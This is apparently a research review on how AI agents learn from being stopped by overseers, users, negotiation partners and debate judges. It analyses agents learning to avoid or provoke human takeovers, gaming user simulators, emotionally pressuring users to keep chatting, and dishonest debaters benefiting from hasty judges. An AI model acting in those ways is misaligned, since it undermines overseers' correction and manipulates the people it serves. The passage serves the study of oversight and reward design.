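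Overseers can also miss mistakes or stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. Missed mistakes did RIFT little harm: its success rate was still 0.98 when the overseer had a 98% chance of missing each one. Wrongful stops did more damage because they ended episodes before the agent could see what came next. When a good run had a 98% chance of being wrongly stopped, RIFT's success rate fell to 0.78. At 99%, it was 0.61, about the same as RLIF's 0.59.

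### A stop that carries no penalty

In the zero-penalty test from the first section, Pronovost and colleagues labelled each stop a termination, and the lander learned to avoid stops while its success rate collapsed. The pull toward the starting policy was too weak to prevent this. The agent loses only a little at each step by moving away from that policy, whereas a termination removes the value of all later steps at once, so the agent can gain overall by abandoning what it knew to keep the episode going.

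As the previous section noted, how much an agent loses when it is stopped also depends on how much reward it had ahead of it. Suppose the explicit penalty is 1, γ is 0.99, and the agent expects 20 from the rest of the episode. A stop then reduces its expected return by 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8. Near the end, when it expects only 2 more, a stop reduces it by about 3. The agent therefore learns from a penalty about seven times as large for the early mistake, even if the overseer objects equally to both.

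RIFT therefore treats a stop as a truncation, so that it costs exactly 1 whenever it comes. The RIFT agents in the experiments above still learned to avoid stops, but because of a penalty that the researchers had chosen, which they could weigh against the pull of the starting policy. When the researchers removed the penalty and did not treat stops as terminations, the agent stayed close to its starting policy, as it should. (They first had to correct a separate instability in how the software calculated the starting policy's action probabilities.)

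### How people decide to step in

In all of Pronovost and colleagues' experiments, the overseer was a program. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied people who supervised robots while the robots learned. These overseers took control when they saw fit, steered for a while, and handed control back without ending the episode.

Eight people with experience operating robots remotely supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, such as lifting an object. To judge what had prompted a person to take over each time, the researchers trained a separate, highly skilled agent on each task and used its value estimates to rate every moment of the recordings. Just before a takeover, the robot's latest action was about as good as at other times, but its recent progress had stalled or reversed. People seem to have stepped in because the robot had gone a while without making progress,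 rather than because it had just made a bad move.

This supports Tennenholtz and colleagues' assumption that a stop depends on the history of the episode. But recent progress is only a rough guide to when a person will intervene. On recordings the researchers had set aside, a rule based on progress caught 61% of the moments when a person was in control, and 17.5% of its flags were correct. A rule based on the latest action caught 45%, and 11% of its flags were correct.

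People tend to stop agents that get nowhere, so they would also stop a lander that hovers forever. An agent may therefore learn more from their stops than from those of an overseer who cares only about safety. But people need time to notice that progress has stalled, so they intervene late, and delay was the problem RLIF handled worst.

Teegavarapu and colleagues then had four people supervise six learning methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 training runs. RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. Pronovost and colleagues trained their agents for 2.5 million steps, far more than a person would supervise. The failure with real people may therefore show only that RLIF learns too slowly, not that it would have settled on useless behaviour.

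The choice of simulated overseer also affects which methods appear to work best. When Teegavarapu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simulated overseer that reacted to stalled progress, the six methods ranked in the same order as with real people. An overseer that reacted to the latest action gave a different order. Pronovost and colleagues mostly used the second kind, so their exact success rates may not carry over to people. However, the test was small, with only six methods and four people.

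People were also not very good at correcting the robot. Their corrections left it about three times as many steps from success as the best available action would have, and 30% of the takeovers moved it further from success.

### Helping the person decide

Menkes and colleagues leave the agent unchanged and try to teach the overseer when to halt it. They propose showing the overseer a few recorded episodes beforehand, chosen to reveal how the agent behaves. In the version they tested, a selection is good if a separate program can learn from it to predict the agent's actions in situations outside the selection. Trying every combination of recordings would take too long, so a search algorithm repeatedly mixes the best selections found so far.

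The test used a simulated highway and a car that drove well in three lanes but badly in the leftmost one, where it only accelerated or only braked. Each of the 160 participants watched five episodes, selected either well or poorly according to the score. They then saw ten pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. In five of the pairs, one scene was the right choice because the car was about to drive badly. Participants who had seen the better selection chose correctly more often (p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognize the leftmost lane as the problem.

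An earlier pilot suggested that a program and a person may learn different things from the same recordings. When the selected recordings included crashes, participants tended to associate the agent with crashing, regardless of its speed or lane changes. A selection very informative for a program could therefore make a person too quick to halt the agent.

The car in this study did not learn, and participants judged paused scenes instead of supervising a moving car. Better-placed stops should make it easier for an agent to learn from its overseer, but the recordings would go out of date as the agent changed, so someone would have to keep replacing them.

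### What would make these agents seek the stop

Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding being stopped is part of earning reward, not a separate goal as it may appear, because an agent that lasts longer can collect more. This is true in their model because every reward lies between 0 and 1, so continuing never makes the agent worse off.

Suppose Backseat Driver instead gave the car a reward of −0.1 for every decision it spent behind another vehicle. This would also encourage overtaking, but no reward would be positive. A car in heavy traffic that expected to lose another 5 points would therefore benefit if the passenger stopped it. Raising the probability of a stop by ten percentage points would increase its expected total reward by 0.5. TermPG would still learn accurately what passengers dislike, but the car would have a reason to do more of it, perhaps by swerving between lanes until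 the passenger stopped it.

An agent may also seek to be stopped if stopping leads to more reward. People are unlikely to reward an emergency stop on purpose, but it can happen by accident when a person takes over and finishes the job. Suppose a robot has a 30% chance of completing a task alone and an 80% chance if a person takes over, and success gives a reward of 1. If the robot gets credit for the person's success, its expected reward is 0.8 with a takeover and 0.3 without one, so an action that makes a takeover 20 percentage points more likely raises its expected reward by 0.1. If the robot gets no reward for success after a takeover, the same action lowers its expected reward by 0.06.

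If a robot gets credit for successes that depended on a person's help, an overseer who is better at the task gives it a reason to get into trouble. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026), which concerns robots controlled by models that combine vision and language, warns that crediting the whole episode reinforces the mistakes that made a person step in. Its method applies the outcome only to what the robot does after the person hands back control. The robot still copies the person's corrections, but its steps before the intervention get neither credit for a success nor blame for a failure.

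*TORL-VLA* (2026) uses a separate value estimate that excludes any success achieved after a takeover. In tests on a real robot that had to lock a latch, this estimate distinguished the moments just before a takeover from normal operation much better than an estimate of the task reward did. The robot learns to avoid takeovers because each one ends its chance to earn credit for success. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that an agent rewarded for finishing a task may learn to avoid being stopped. The same reward can teach the agent to seek a takeover if it is also rewarded when someone else finishes the task.

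Teegavarapu and colleagues deliberately reward takeovers. Their method adds a bonus to every step on which a person is in control, to encourage the robot to explore the places the person steered it toward. The danger is that bootstrapping carries the bonus back to steps before the takeover. With a bonus of 0.5 and a γ of 0.99, a step ten places before the takeover could gain about 0.45 in estimated value, even though it was part of the stall that made the person intervene.

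The learner keeps two value estimates so that the bonus raises the value of the person's corrections but not of the steps that led up to them. One estimate includes the bonus and guides the robot's behaviour. The other includes only the task reward, and the learner always bootstraps from it.

When the researchers used a single estimate in a simple grid world, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck on its way to the goal. In simulated robot tasks, larger bonuses led to lower success rates. These experiments did not test whether the agents were trying to provoke takeovers, and the inflated estimates could have misled them without giving them that aim. But people step in when progress stalls, so an agent that did learn to value takeovers could get one by doing nothing.

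With two estimates, robots that received the bonus needed less help than robots trained by the same method without it. In a task where a two-armed robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, people took control 17 times during training with the bonus and 36 times without it. After training, the robot that had received the bonus completed the task in half of its attempts, while the robot that hadn't received it never completed the task.

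## How do conversational agents learn when to close?

People usually halt a robot because something has gone wrong. They end conversations for that reason or because they have what they came for, and they often don't say which. The designer of a conversational agent has to decide how much to reward a finished conversation and how much to penalize each further turn. These two values strongly influence when the agent learns to close.

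### A bonus for success and a charge for every turn

*Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (Shi and Yu, 2018) describes the traditional reward for an agent that carries out a task, such as looking up buses. The agent receives a positive constant, for example 20, for completing the task, zero or a negative number for failing, and −1 for every extra turn, so that it finishes sooner. *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (Liu, Tür and colleagues, 2018) uses the same kind of reward for agents that find restaurants and book cinema tickets.

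Suppose the agent expects to need n more turns and has a chance p of succeeding. Carrying on is worth 20p − n. If failure costs nothing extra, closing now is worth 0, so the agent should go on only if

p > n/20.

With a reward of 20 for success and −1 for each turn, an agent that expects to need five more turns should continue only if its chance of success is at least 25%, and with fifteen more turns it needs 75%. If a problem would take more than 20 further turns, the agent does better to close even when it is certain it would solve the problem by continuing, which few designers would choose.

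An agent that is slightly too pessimistic gives up on people it could have helped. Suppose solving a caller's problem earns 20 points, each turn deducts 1, and the agent has a 40% chance of solving the problem in six more turns. Carrying on is then worth 8 − 6 = 2 points. If the agent estimates its chance at 25%, it values carrying on at 5 − 6 = −1 and closes the conversation, so it gets no evidence that the estimate was too low. An agent that is too optimistic carries on, fails more often than it predicted, and lowers its estimate. So the mistakes that last tend to be the ones that make the agent quit, unless training forces it to keep trying actions it rates poorly.

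The problem is worst at the start of training. A new agent that completes one booking in ten and takes ten turns per attempt has an expected return of 2 − 10 = −8, which it can immediately improve by ending the conversation. Kostrikov and colleagues saw untrained agents end episodes early in the same way in imitation learning.

A penalty for failure can make the agent persist longer or give up sooner, depending on what counts as failure. If every conversation that ends without success carries a penalty of 10, the agent should continue when p is above n/30, which is 20% with six turns left. If the agent can avoid the penalty by transferring the caller to a person, the threshold rises to (n + 10)/30, or 53% with six turns left.

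Liu and colleagues first trained the agent on recorded dialogues, then had an expert correct its mistakes in live ones, and only then used this reward to let it learn from success and failure. They chose this order because learning from scratch takes too many conversations, but it should also protect against quitting, since the agent already has a fair chance of success when the penalty for each turn begins. Shi and Yu's agent could not finish before it had the facts, because their simulated bus service blocked impossible actions, such as giving information about a place the user had not yet mentioned.

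A flat penalty is also the same for a useful question and a maddening one. Shi and Yu instead rewarded the agent at each turn according to an estimate of the user's mood. In the recordings they used, people interrupted the system in about a third of their utterances, and the number of interruptions so far was the most informative conversational sign of a bad mood. That count resembles the running total of hidden costs that Tennenholtz and colleagues use to predict a stop. On the bus task, adding the mood estimate made dialogues shorter and more successful.

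### Whether an answer ends the conversation

The value of asking one more question depends on who decides when the conversation ends. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that compares the value of asking a clarifying question with the value of acting immediately. It does this by simulating how the user would reply in each case.

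Suppose a request has two possible meanings and the assistant thinks one of them is 60% likely. The right answer scores 10, minus 1 if the user first has to answer a question or correct a wrong answer. If the first answer ends the conversation, answering at once scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average and asking first scores 10 − 1 = 9, so the assistant should ask. If the user decides when to stop, the user corrects a wrong answer, and answering at once scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6 on average, so the assistant should answer without asking.

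Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant drew this distinction on a set of ambiguous questions. When users could correct it, it often concluded that asking had no advantage. In a separate test on planning household tasks, it asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask clarifying questions, yet it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with the other model's 44%. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at judging when to ask, and they generally asked less the more they reasoned.

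This assistant calculates when to ask rather than learning it through reward, but the calculation suggests what training would teach. An agent should learn to ask a lot if its training episodes end with its first answer. If it trains with patient users who always correct it, it should learn to guess, and it will then do badly with people who take the first answer and leave.

### When a deal ends the episode

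In a negotiation, an agent can end the conversation by accepting a deal, and the other side can end it by accepting or walking away. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had agents and people divide a few books, hats and balls. Each side had its own private values for the items, which added up to 10 points for the whole set. A dialogue ended when one side marked a deal as agreed. After ten turns, either side could also leave without a deal, which gave both 0 points.

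The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people, and it was too willing to compromise. One reason they give is that there are only a few ways to say yes and many ways to make a counter-offer, so any particular "yes" is more likely than any particular counter-offer. A model that picks likely words will therefore tend to accept, which can close a negotiation early even when training involves no reward.

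They then improved the model in two ways. They trained it by reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of the imitation model and had it plan ahead by simulating how the dialogue might continue after each of ten candidate messages. The agent with both improvements reached a deal with the imitation model 94.4% of the time and scored 8.3 on average, compared with 4.2 for its opponent.

With people, the agent reached a deal only 57.2% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the plain imitation model. Its dialogues were longer (7.2 turns against 5.3), and it often just rephrased the same demand. The imitation model tended to give in to this, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. When the agent did get a deal, the deal was better (8.0 points against 6.2), but the lost deals cancelled the gain, leaving its overall average at 4.6 against the imitation model's 4.7.

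A good negotiator needs to know how its behaviour affects its partner's decision to stop. The agent had learned this, but from a partner that almost never walked out. Repeating the same demand, which had made a good ending more likely in training, made a bad ending more likely with people.

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, found the same failure in haggling over goods from the website Craigslist. They also trained otherwise similar agents on different rewards, which makes it possible to see what each reward did to the ending. Some of their agents learned to choose words directly. Others learned to choose moves, such as "propose $50", and a separate component turned each move into a sentence. Utility measures how good the price was for the agent. It is 1 at the agent's own target price and 0 halfway between the two sides' targets.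 During reinforcement learning, a conversation with no deal scored −1. Workers recruited online then negotiated with the agents:

| Negotiator | Deals reached | Utility | Turns | Human-likeness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | −0.07 | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| Imitation, choosing words | 75% | −0.32 | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| Imitation, choosing moves | 84% | 0.06 | 14.0 | 3.3 |
| Choosing moves, rewarded for utility | 22% | 1.00 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
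| Choosing moves, rewarded for length | 40% | 0.89 | 11.8 | 3.0 |
| Imitation of moves, with hand-written bargaining rules | 75% | 0.23 | 11.4 | 3.6 |

The agent that imitated words settled quickly and on poor terms. He et al. explain this much as Lewis et al. do: phrases like "deal" and "I can do that" are common in negotiations, so the agent used them often. The agent rewarded for utility refused to compromise. It rarely reached a deal, but got its full price when it did.

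The agent did badly even on the reward it was trained to maximize. If the utilities in the table are averages over completed deals, as they appear to be, its average reward with people was 0.22 × 1 − 0.78 = −0.56. The imitation agent it started from would have averaged 0.84 × 0.06 − 0.16 = −0.11. The training partner was again a model that gave in after a few turns of insistence. The hand-written rules, which made the agent split the difference whenever it made a counter-offer, restored most of the deals.

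The agent rewarded for length learned to put off ending the conversation. As a buyer, it phrased 42.4% of its messages as questions, compared with 30.2% for the other models. It also tended to wait for its partner to submit the formal offer, even after the two had agreed on a price. With people, however, its Craigslist conversations were shorter than those of the imitation agent it started from, while in the game with books, hats and balls they were longer, at 11.0 turns compared with 7.0. He and colleagues also gave the same reward to an agent that chose individual words. It ended up with three sentences, which it repeated until the other side named a price.

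### Do agents learn phrases that make the other side stop?

Lewis and colleagues report that their strongest agent often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. They suggest that in the human dialogues, messages that opened this way usually came near the end, and partners rarely kept negotiating after them. If so, an agent that plans with a model of those dialogues would calculate that opening with these words makes its offer more likely to be accepted.

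This is the closest example of a learned closing phrase in the studies discussed here, but none of them demonstrates the effect. Lewis and colleagues offer the explanation as one possibility and did not test it. They don't report how often the imitation model did the same, so the habit might be a language error that reward training did not cause. A proper test would compare how often the agent uses the phrase before and after reward training, then delete it from a random half of the messages and see whether partners accept less often. The phrase also seems to have worked badly with people, who found it frustrating.

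### Language models that settle too easily

Modern language models seem more inclined to give in than to hold out. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, report that models concede too early and favor even splits. They cite a 2024 study by Davidson and colleagues in which models frequently accepted dominated offers, which are worse than another option they had. In Albayaydh and Zhao's own trials, with 30 negotiations per condition, free-form bargaining ended in a deal about 97% of the time with one model and 93.3% with another. When the agents had to use a fixed format for offers and replies, every negotiation ended in a deal.

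So two language models almost never walk away from a negotiation with each other, unlike the people who negotiated with Lewis and colleagues' agent. A high rate of agreement doesn't show that the deals were good. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that training on human ratings, which favours agreeable answers in general, may be one cause of early concessions. If they are right, models learned the habit in ordinary chats, where agreeing with the user does them no harm, and carried it over to negotiations, where it can get them a worse deal. But Albayaydh and Zhao did not train any agents, so they cannot separate this effect from poor reasoning about the offers.

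### Users who leave satisfied and users who give up

In most chats with an assistant, the user is the overseer. A user might close the window after getting a working recipe or after getting three wrong answers, and the log looks the same in both cases. *Flipping the Dialogue* notes that users typically leave without giving any explicit feedback.

Distinguishing satisfied users from those who have given up matters a great deal if the agent loses a point for each turn. Suppose the engineers treat any conversation that the user ends within 20 turns as resolved, and give the agent 20 points for it. An agent that solves the problem in eight turns earns 12 points, while one that drives the user away in two turns earns 18. An agent can therefore learn to drive users away without any specific reward for rudeness, because the system counts both conversations as resolved.

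Training with simulated users adds another difficulty, because the simulator has to decide when to leave and many simulators are bad at it. *Flipping the Dialogue* measures how well simulators predict the point at which real people stopped. Its F1 score is 100 if the simulator ends every conversation exactly where the person did, and it falls when the simulator misses real endings or ends too soon. GPT-4o, an assistant model instructed to act as a user, scored 1.38, and its smaller version scored 15.31. Both were told to end the conversation once the simulated user's goal was met, but they rarely did.

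UserLM-8b, a model trained specifically to play users, scored 63.54, which is a large improvement but far from perfect. The researchers trained it on about 344,000 real conversations to produce an end marker after the assistant's last message in each. The marker follows that message whether the person left happy or fed up, so an agent that trains with such a simulator could learn what makes people leave without learning which departures to avoid.

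*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* describes a later model, UserLM-2.0, trained with a reward for ending conversations properly. The simulator gets +0.2 if it ends the conversation after covering all of its sub-goals, −0.2 if it ends earlier, and 0 if it never ends the conversation. Ending therefore has a higher expected reward than never ending once the chance that it has covered everything exceeds 50%. After training, it ended 82.8% of its conversations with an end marker, compared with 62.5% before. Without the reward for ending, the figure was 32.6%. These percentages measure only whether the marker appeared, not whether it came at the right time.

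A sub-goal counts as covered once the simulated user has mentioned it, however well or badly the assistant dealt with it. UserLM-2.0 therefore learns to leave once it has mentioned every sub-goal. A simulated user that gives up halfway because the answers are useless would lose 0.2, so the training discourages departures that would show an agent it is doing badly. That may be fine for a benchmark, where a simulator that quits early makes the assistant look worse than it is, but it is less suitable for teaching an agent that people have limited patience.

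### Learning one simulator's habits

The negotiating agents learned that their training partner would give in. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents built on large language models still adapt too closely to whoever plays the user. Zeng and colleagues trained customer-service agents with a simulated user that could end the episode by sending a stop signal, and they tested two settings for how random the simulator's messages were. The agent trained with the less random simulator earned more reward, and sooner, but did worse on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench than the agent trained with the more random one. They call this problem user-simulator hacking.

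Rising reward during training is therefore weak evidence that an agent is serving people better, because part of the rise may come from learning one simulator's phrasing. Zeng and colleagues did not report separately on endings. But if a simulator always sends its stop signal after a certain kind of summary, an agent could learn to produce that summary just as easily.

Better user simulators help agents learn. *MIMESIS* trains a simulator to display 13 behaviour patterns found in real conversations and to produce a private thought before each message. Across eight environments, agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. This held for all nine user models in the final tests, none of which the agents had trained with. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) points to a related strategy from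 research on games, in which an agent trains with a population of different partners.

Making the simulated users more difficult is not enough by itself. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compares agents trained with strong simulated users and with weak ones, who leave out things the agent needs to know. In tests of a small model on τ²-bench, the agents trained with weak users were no better at serving weak users than the agents trained with strong ones. Their success rate fell less when they were switched from strong users to weak ones, but only because it was lower with strong users to begin with. According to the paper, the agents lacked a way to keep track of what the task required and what was still missing. An agent needs the same thing to judge whether it is time to close.

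UserLM-2.0 describes a similar problem in training a user simulator. The simulator was rewarded for fooling a program that tried to tell simulated users from real ones. When that program stayed fixed, the simulator reached the maximum reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. Retraining the program every 25 steps made this strategy harder to sustain. Regularly retraining an overseer that can end an episode might also help, since habits that keep changing are harder to exploit.

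### Rewards for keeping people talking

Unlike a help desk, a company that earns money from engagement has an incentive to prolong conversations. An agent that receives a positive reward for each turn and nothing for saying goodbye benefits from anything that makes the conversation less likely to end.

In *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained agents directly on this incentive. They used 3.4 million conversations between players of an online game and its computer-controlled characters to train a simulated player that begins each reply with a marker for "continue" or "terminate". The correlation between the lengths of its conversations and those of real players rose from −0.46 before training to 0.74 afterwards.

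The dialogue agent's reward at each turn is 1 − p, where p is a score based on the probability that the simulated player will leave:

p = α × 2 × P(terminate), up to a maximum of 1.

At first α was 1, so the conversation ended when the simulator's probability of leaving reached 50%. The researchers slowly raised α to 1.2 over 100 training steps. At that value, the score reaches its maximum when the probability is about 42%, so the simulated player became less patient as the agent improved.

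In one example, a player complains about work and jokes that the character should kidnap the boss. The character makes light of it, and the risk that the player will leave rises to 0.63. The character then offers to teach the player how to slack off unnoticed, and the risk drops to 0.33 and then to 0.17. Changing the subject like this may be good conversation or a way to keep someone who was about to leave, and the reward is the same for both.

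Over the whole test, the average conversation with the simulated player grew by about a third, from 3.91 exchanges to 5.23. With five human evaluators, who did not know which model they were talking to, it grew by 9%, from 4.53 to 4.95. Their ratings of how engaging the agent was hardly changed, from 2.79 to 2.77 on a four-point scale, while a language model's ratings of the same quality improved. With so few evaluators, the differences in the human results could be noise. Peng and colleagues warn that agents may prolong conversations with pointless questions or by pressing the user to stay.

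When a user says goodbye, a companion app has one more chance to keep them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) finds that a substantial share of users, especially more engaged ones, tell the app they are leaving, as if they owed it a farewell. The paper then examines whether popular companion apps reply with emotional pressure to prolong the conversation. Most of these apps earn money through subscriptions, purchases and advertising. The researchers included Flourish as a contrast because they expected it not to manipulate users this way.

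Companies have an obvious commercial motive for manipulative replies to goodbyes, but a study of finished apps can't show where such a reply came from. A company might have written it into the character's instructions. The model might have picked it up from fiction and romantic chat in its training data, or learned it because earlier users who received such replies stayed longer. Only in the last case would the agent have learned to delay the end of the conversation. Peng and colleagues' experiment shows that an agent can learn this, at least with a simulated user.

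### Scoring what happens afterwards

One way to remove the incentive to close too early or too late is to score something that the ending doesn't change. Zeng and colleagues do this for customer service. Each task comes with a database and a record of how the database should look when the agent has finished, for instance with one flight cancelled and another booked. The agent succeeds only if the final database matches that record, apart from technical details such as timestamps, so it gains nothing from persuading the simulated user that the booking has gone through.

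They also calculate how much progress the agent makes at each step. If D₀ is the number of differences between the starting database and the target, and D is the number that remain, then progress is essentially

P = 1 − D/D₀.

The step reward is the change in P, or a fixed penalty if the agent breaks a rule. When a task needs four changes, each correct one adds 0.25, and undoing one subtracts 0.25. Apart from penalties, these rewards add up to the final value of P no matter how many turns the conversation takes. An agent rewarded this way would have no reason to prolong the conversation, and if it ended early, the agent would miss the reward for any changes it hadn't made. In practice, Zeng and colleagues used only the negative step rewards, as a correction to the score for final success. Their larger model scored 62.7% on τ²-bench before reinforcement learning and 79.5% after, although the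 gain reflects the whole training method and not just the way endings were scored.

A correct database at the moment of closing still doesn't guarantee that the customer's problem is solved. An internet connection may work during the call and fail the next morning. Suppose a support agent has found a fix that has a 50% chance of lasting, and two more turns of testing would raise this to 80%. The customer would confirm success 90% of the time either way. If success earns 20 and each further turn subtracts 1, a reward based on the customer's confirmation averages 18 for closing now and 16 for testing first. A reward based on whether the connection still works a week later averages 10 for closing now and 14 for testing first, so it teaches the agent to test.

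None of the studies discussed here trains an agent on whether a problem stayed solved, so they don't test this remedy. It also has practical problems: the reward arrives a week late, other people may have worked on the problem in the meantime, and many customers never report back. Counting a case as solved when the customer doesn't return would again confuse satisfied customers with those who have given up. An agent could then earn its reward by being so unhelpful that customers stop calling. The company would have to check the connection itself or contact a random sample of customers, including those who left without saying anything.

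## Who gains when a judge can end a debate early?

On many questions, an overseer has no simple way to check an expert's answer because the expert knows far more than she does. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to oversee AI systems on such questions. Two equally capable experts defend different answers, and a less informed judge decides between them. Each expert gains by exposing the other's false claims, so the judge can hear about flaws she would not have found herself. The proposal works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

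Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert. The expert has to defend one answer, which is wrong half the time, and nobody argues for the other. In both, the judge is the overseer, and in some experiments she also decides when to stop. A refutation comes after the claim it refutes, so a judge who stops between the two hears only the claim.

### An experiment with judge-ended sessions

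In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran 413 sessions in which the judge chose when to stop. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the experts had read and the judge had not. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debating team, served as both experts and judges. In some sessions the language model GPT-4 played the experts. In a debate, each side could write up to 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation from the story. After every round the judge gave a probability for each answer and either ended the session or asked for another round.

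The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who stops at once and reports 50% scores −1. One who gives the correct answer 90% scores −0.15 before the charge for length, and one who gives it 10% scores −3.32. Over many sessions, a judge does best under this rule by reporting what she really believes. The charge was there because a judge with unlimited patience could have had the debaters quote the whole story.

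Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability that the judge finally gave their answer, with no penalty for length. Michael and colleagues left out a penalty because it would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose faster, perhaps by making a worse argument. Suppose the judge will end at about 10% on a debater's answer whatever the debater writes. With a penalty of 0.05 per round, that debater would score higher if the debate ended sooner, and a weak speech might be the quickest way to end it.

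| Setting | Sessions | Judge correct | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human experts, debate was shorter and more accurate than consultancy. The difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy partway through the study, so the mix of participants differed somewhat. With GPT-4 there was no clear difference, probably because it was a poor debater and a poor liar. Dishonest AI consultants deceived the judge 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants.

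In one published pair of transcripts, further rounds led the judge to the right answer in a debate but not in a consultancy. Both concerned why a Soviet spy in a story sold weapons to two Cubans. In the debate, the judge gave 70% to the wrong answer after the first round and 60% to the right one after the second, then ended the debate after the third at 99% for the right answer. In the consultancy, the expert defended the wrong answer. The judge asked for eleven rounds, including long quotations from the beginning and end of the story, and still finished at 60% for the wrong answer. The researchers picked these transcripts because they make the contrast vivid, so they are not typical.

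### How many verdicts came too early

Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of error in every session with human experts that the judge got wrong. In the debates, 25% of the mistakes came after a single round, and another 8% came when the judge stopped immediately after changing sides. These percentages fit a total of 24 mistakes, so they correspond to six and two of the 154 debates. In the consultancies, the first label applies to two sessions and the second to one.

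With so few cases, the percentages could easily have been different. The researchers also don't report how many one-round debates ended in a correct verdict. If judges had stopped 40 debates after one round and got 34 right, their accuracy would have been 85%, about the same as across all the debates. So the figures don't establish that judges made more mistakes because they stopped early, although stopping early is a plausible explanation for these eight.

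The labels describe hasty judges, and the study reports no sign that any debater tried to bring about an early end. In the pilot sessions, debates ended when both debaters agreed to stop, and it was often the honest debater who agreed too soon. Honest debaters knew the story and overestimated how convincing their argument looked to someone who didn't.

The penalty for length doesn't seem large enough to explain the judges' haste. Michael and colleagues set it so that a judge who was 90% sure would gain by continuing even if another round raised her confidence by only two percentage points. They suspect that judges found reading and answering another round a burden, which the score didn't account for. Judges may also have been overconfident. When judges in human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

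### What an early stop is worth to each side

A simplified debate shows who would gain from a hasty judge. Suppose each round produces one piece of evidence, which favours the true answer with probability 0.7. The rounds are independent, the judge starts at 50%, and she knows how reliable the evidence is. After one round she gives 70% to the answer it favours, and she errs 30% of the time. After three rounds she goes with the majority, and she errs only if at least two of the three pieces mislead her:

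3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, or 21.6%.

Now apply the debaters' scoring rule from the experiment. Before any evidence, each side would score log₂(0.5) = −1. After one round, the side with the true answer ends at 70% with probability 0.7 and at 30% otherwise, so its expected score is

0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3) = −0.88.

For the false side the two outcomes are reversed:

0.7 × log₂(0.3) + 0.3 × log₂(0.7) = −1.37.

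One more round therefore raises the true side's expected score by 0.12 and lowers the false side's by 0.37. In the earlier formula, the false side's payoff from stopping, G, is −1, and its continuation value, V, is −1.37. Because G is greater than V, the false side gains when the judge is more likely to stop. If it could raise the chance of stopping now by ten percentage points, its expected score would rise by 0.037 and the true side's would fall by 0.012.

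The false side would prefer to stop at every later point too, even when it is ahead. Honest evidence tends to move a competent judge toward the truth, so on average another round can only lower the false side's score. If the first round favoured the false side, the judge gives its answer 70%, and it scores −0.51 if she stops. One more round would lower its average score to −0.77. If the first round went against it, it scores −1.74 if she stops and an average of −2.18 after another round.

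So leaving out the penalty for length did not make the debaters neutral about when a session ended. In this example, the false side already loses 0.37 by the first round, more than seven times a length penalty of 0.05. But the scoring rule doesn't reward weak speeches, because a debater who gets the judge to stop by arguing badly will be scored when she assigns their side a low probability. The false side wants her to stop while she is still unsure or wrongly convinced.

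All this assumes that the evidence favours the truth. Suppose a skilled liar faces a weak opponent, so that each round points to the true answer only 40% of the time, but the judge still believes the figure is 70%. She then errs 60% of the time after one round and 64.8% after three, so a longer debate helps the liar and stopping early protects the judge. The opening round may also be less reliable than later ones, since neither side has answered the other yet.

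### Stopping at a confidence threshold

Real judges usually stop when they feel sure enough, not after a set number of rounds. Suppose the judge in the example stops as soon as she is at least 80% confident. One round in a side's favour takes her to 70%. A second round for the same side takes her to 84.5%, while a round for the other side takes her back to 50%. She therefore continues until one side is two rounds ahead.

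| When the judge stops | Judge errs | Average rounds | True side's expected score | False side's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 30% | 1 | −0.88 | −1.37 |
| After three rounds | 21.6% | 3 | −0.69 | −2.16 |
| At 80% confidence | 15.5% | 3.4 | −0.62 | −2.31 |

The judge with a threshold errs less often than the one who always hears three rounds, and she reads only slightly more. She uses her extra rounds on debates that are still close. Letting a judge choose when to stop can thus be better than fixing the length, as long as her threshold is high enough and her confidence is justified. With a threshold of 60%, for example, a judge would stop after the first round every time.

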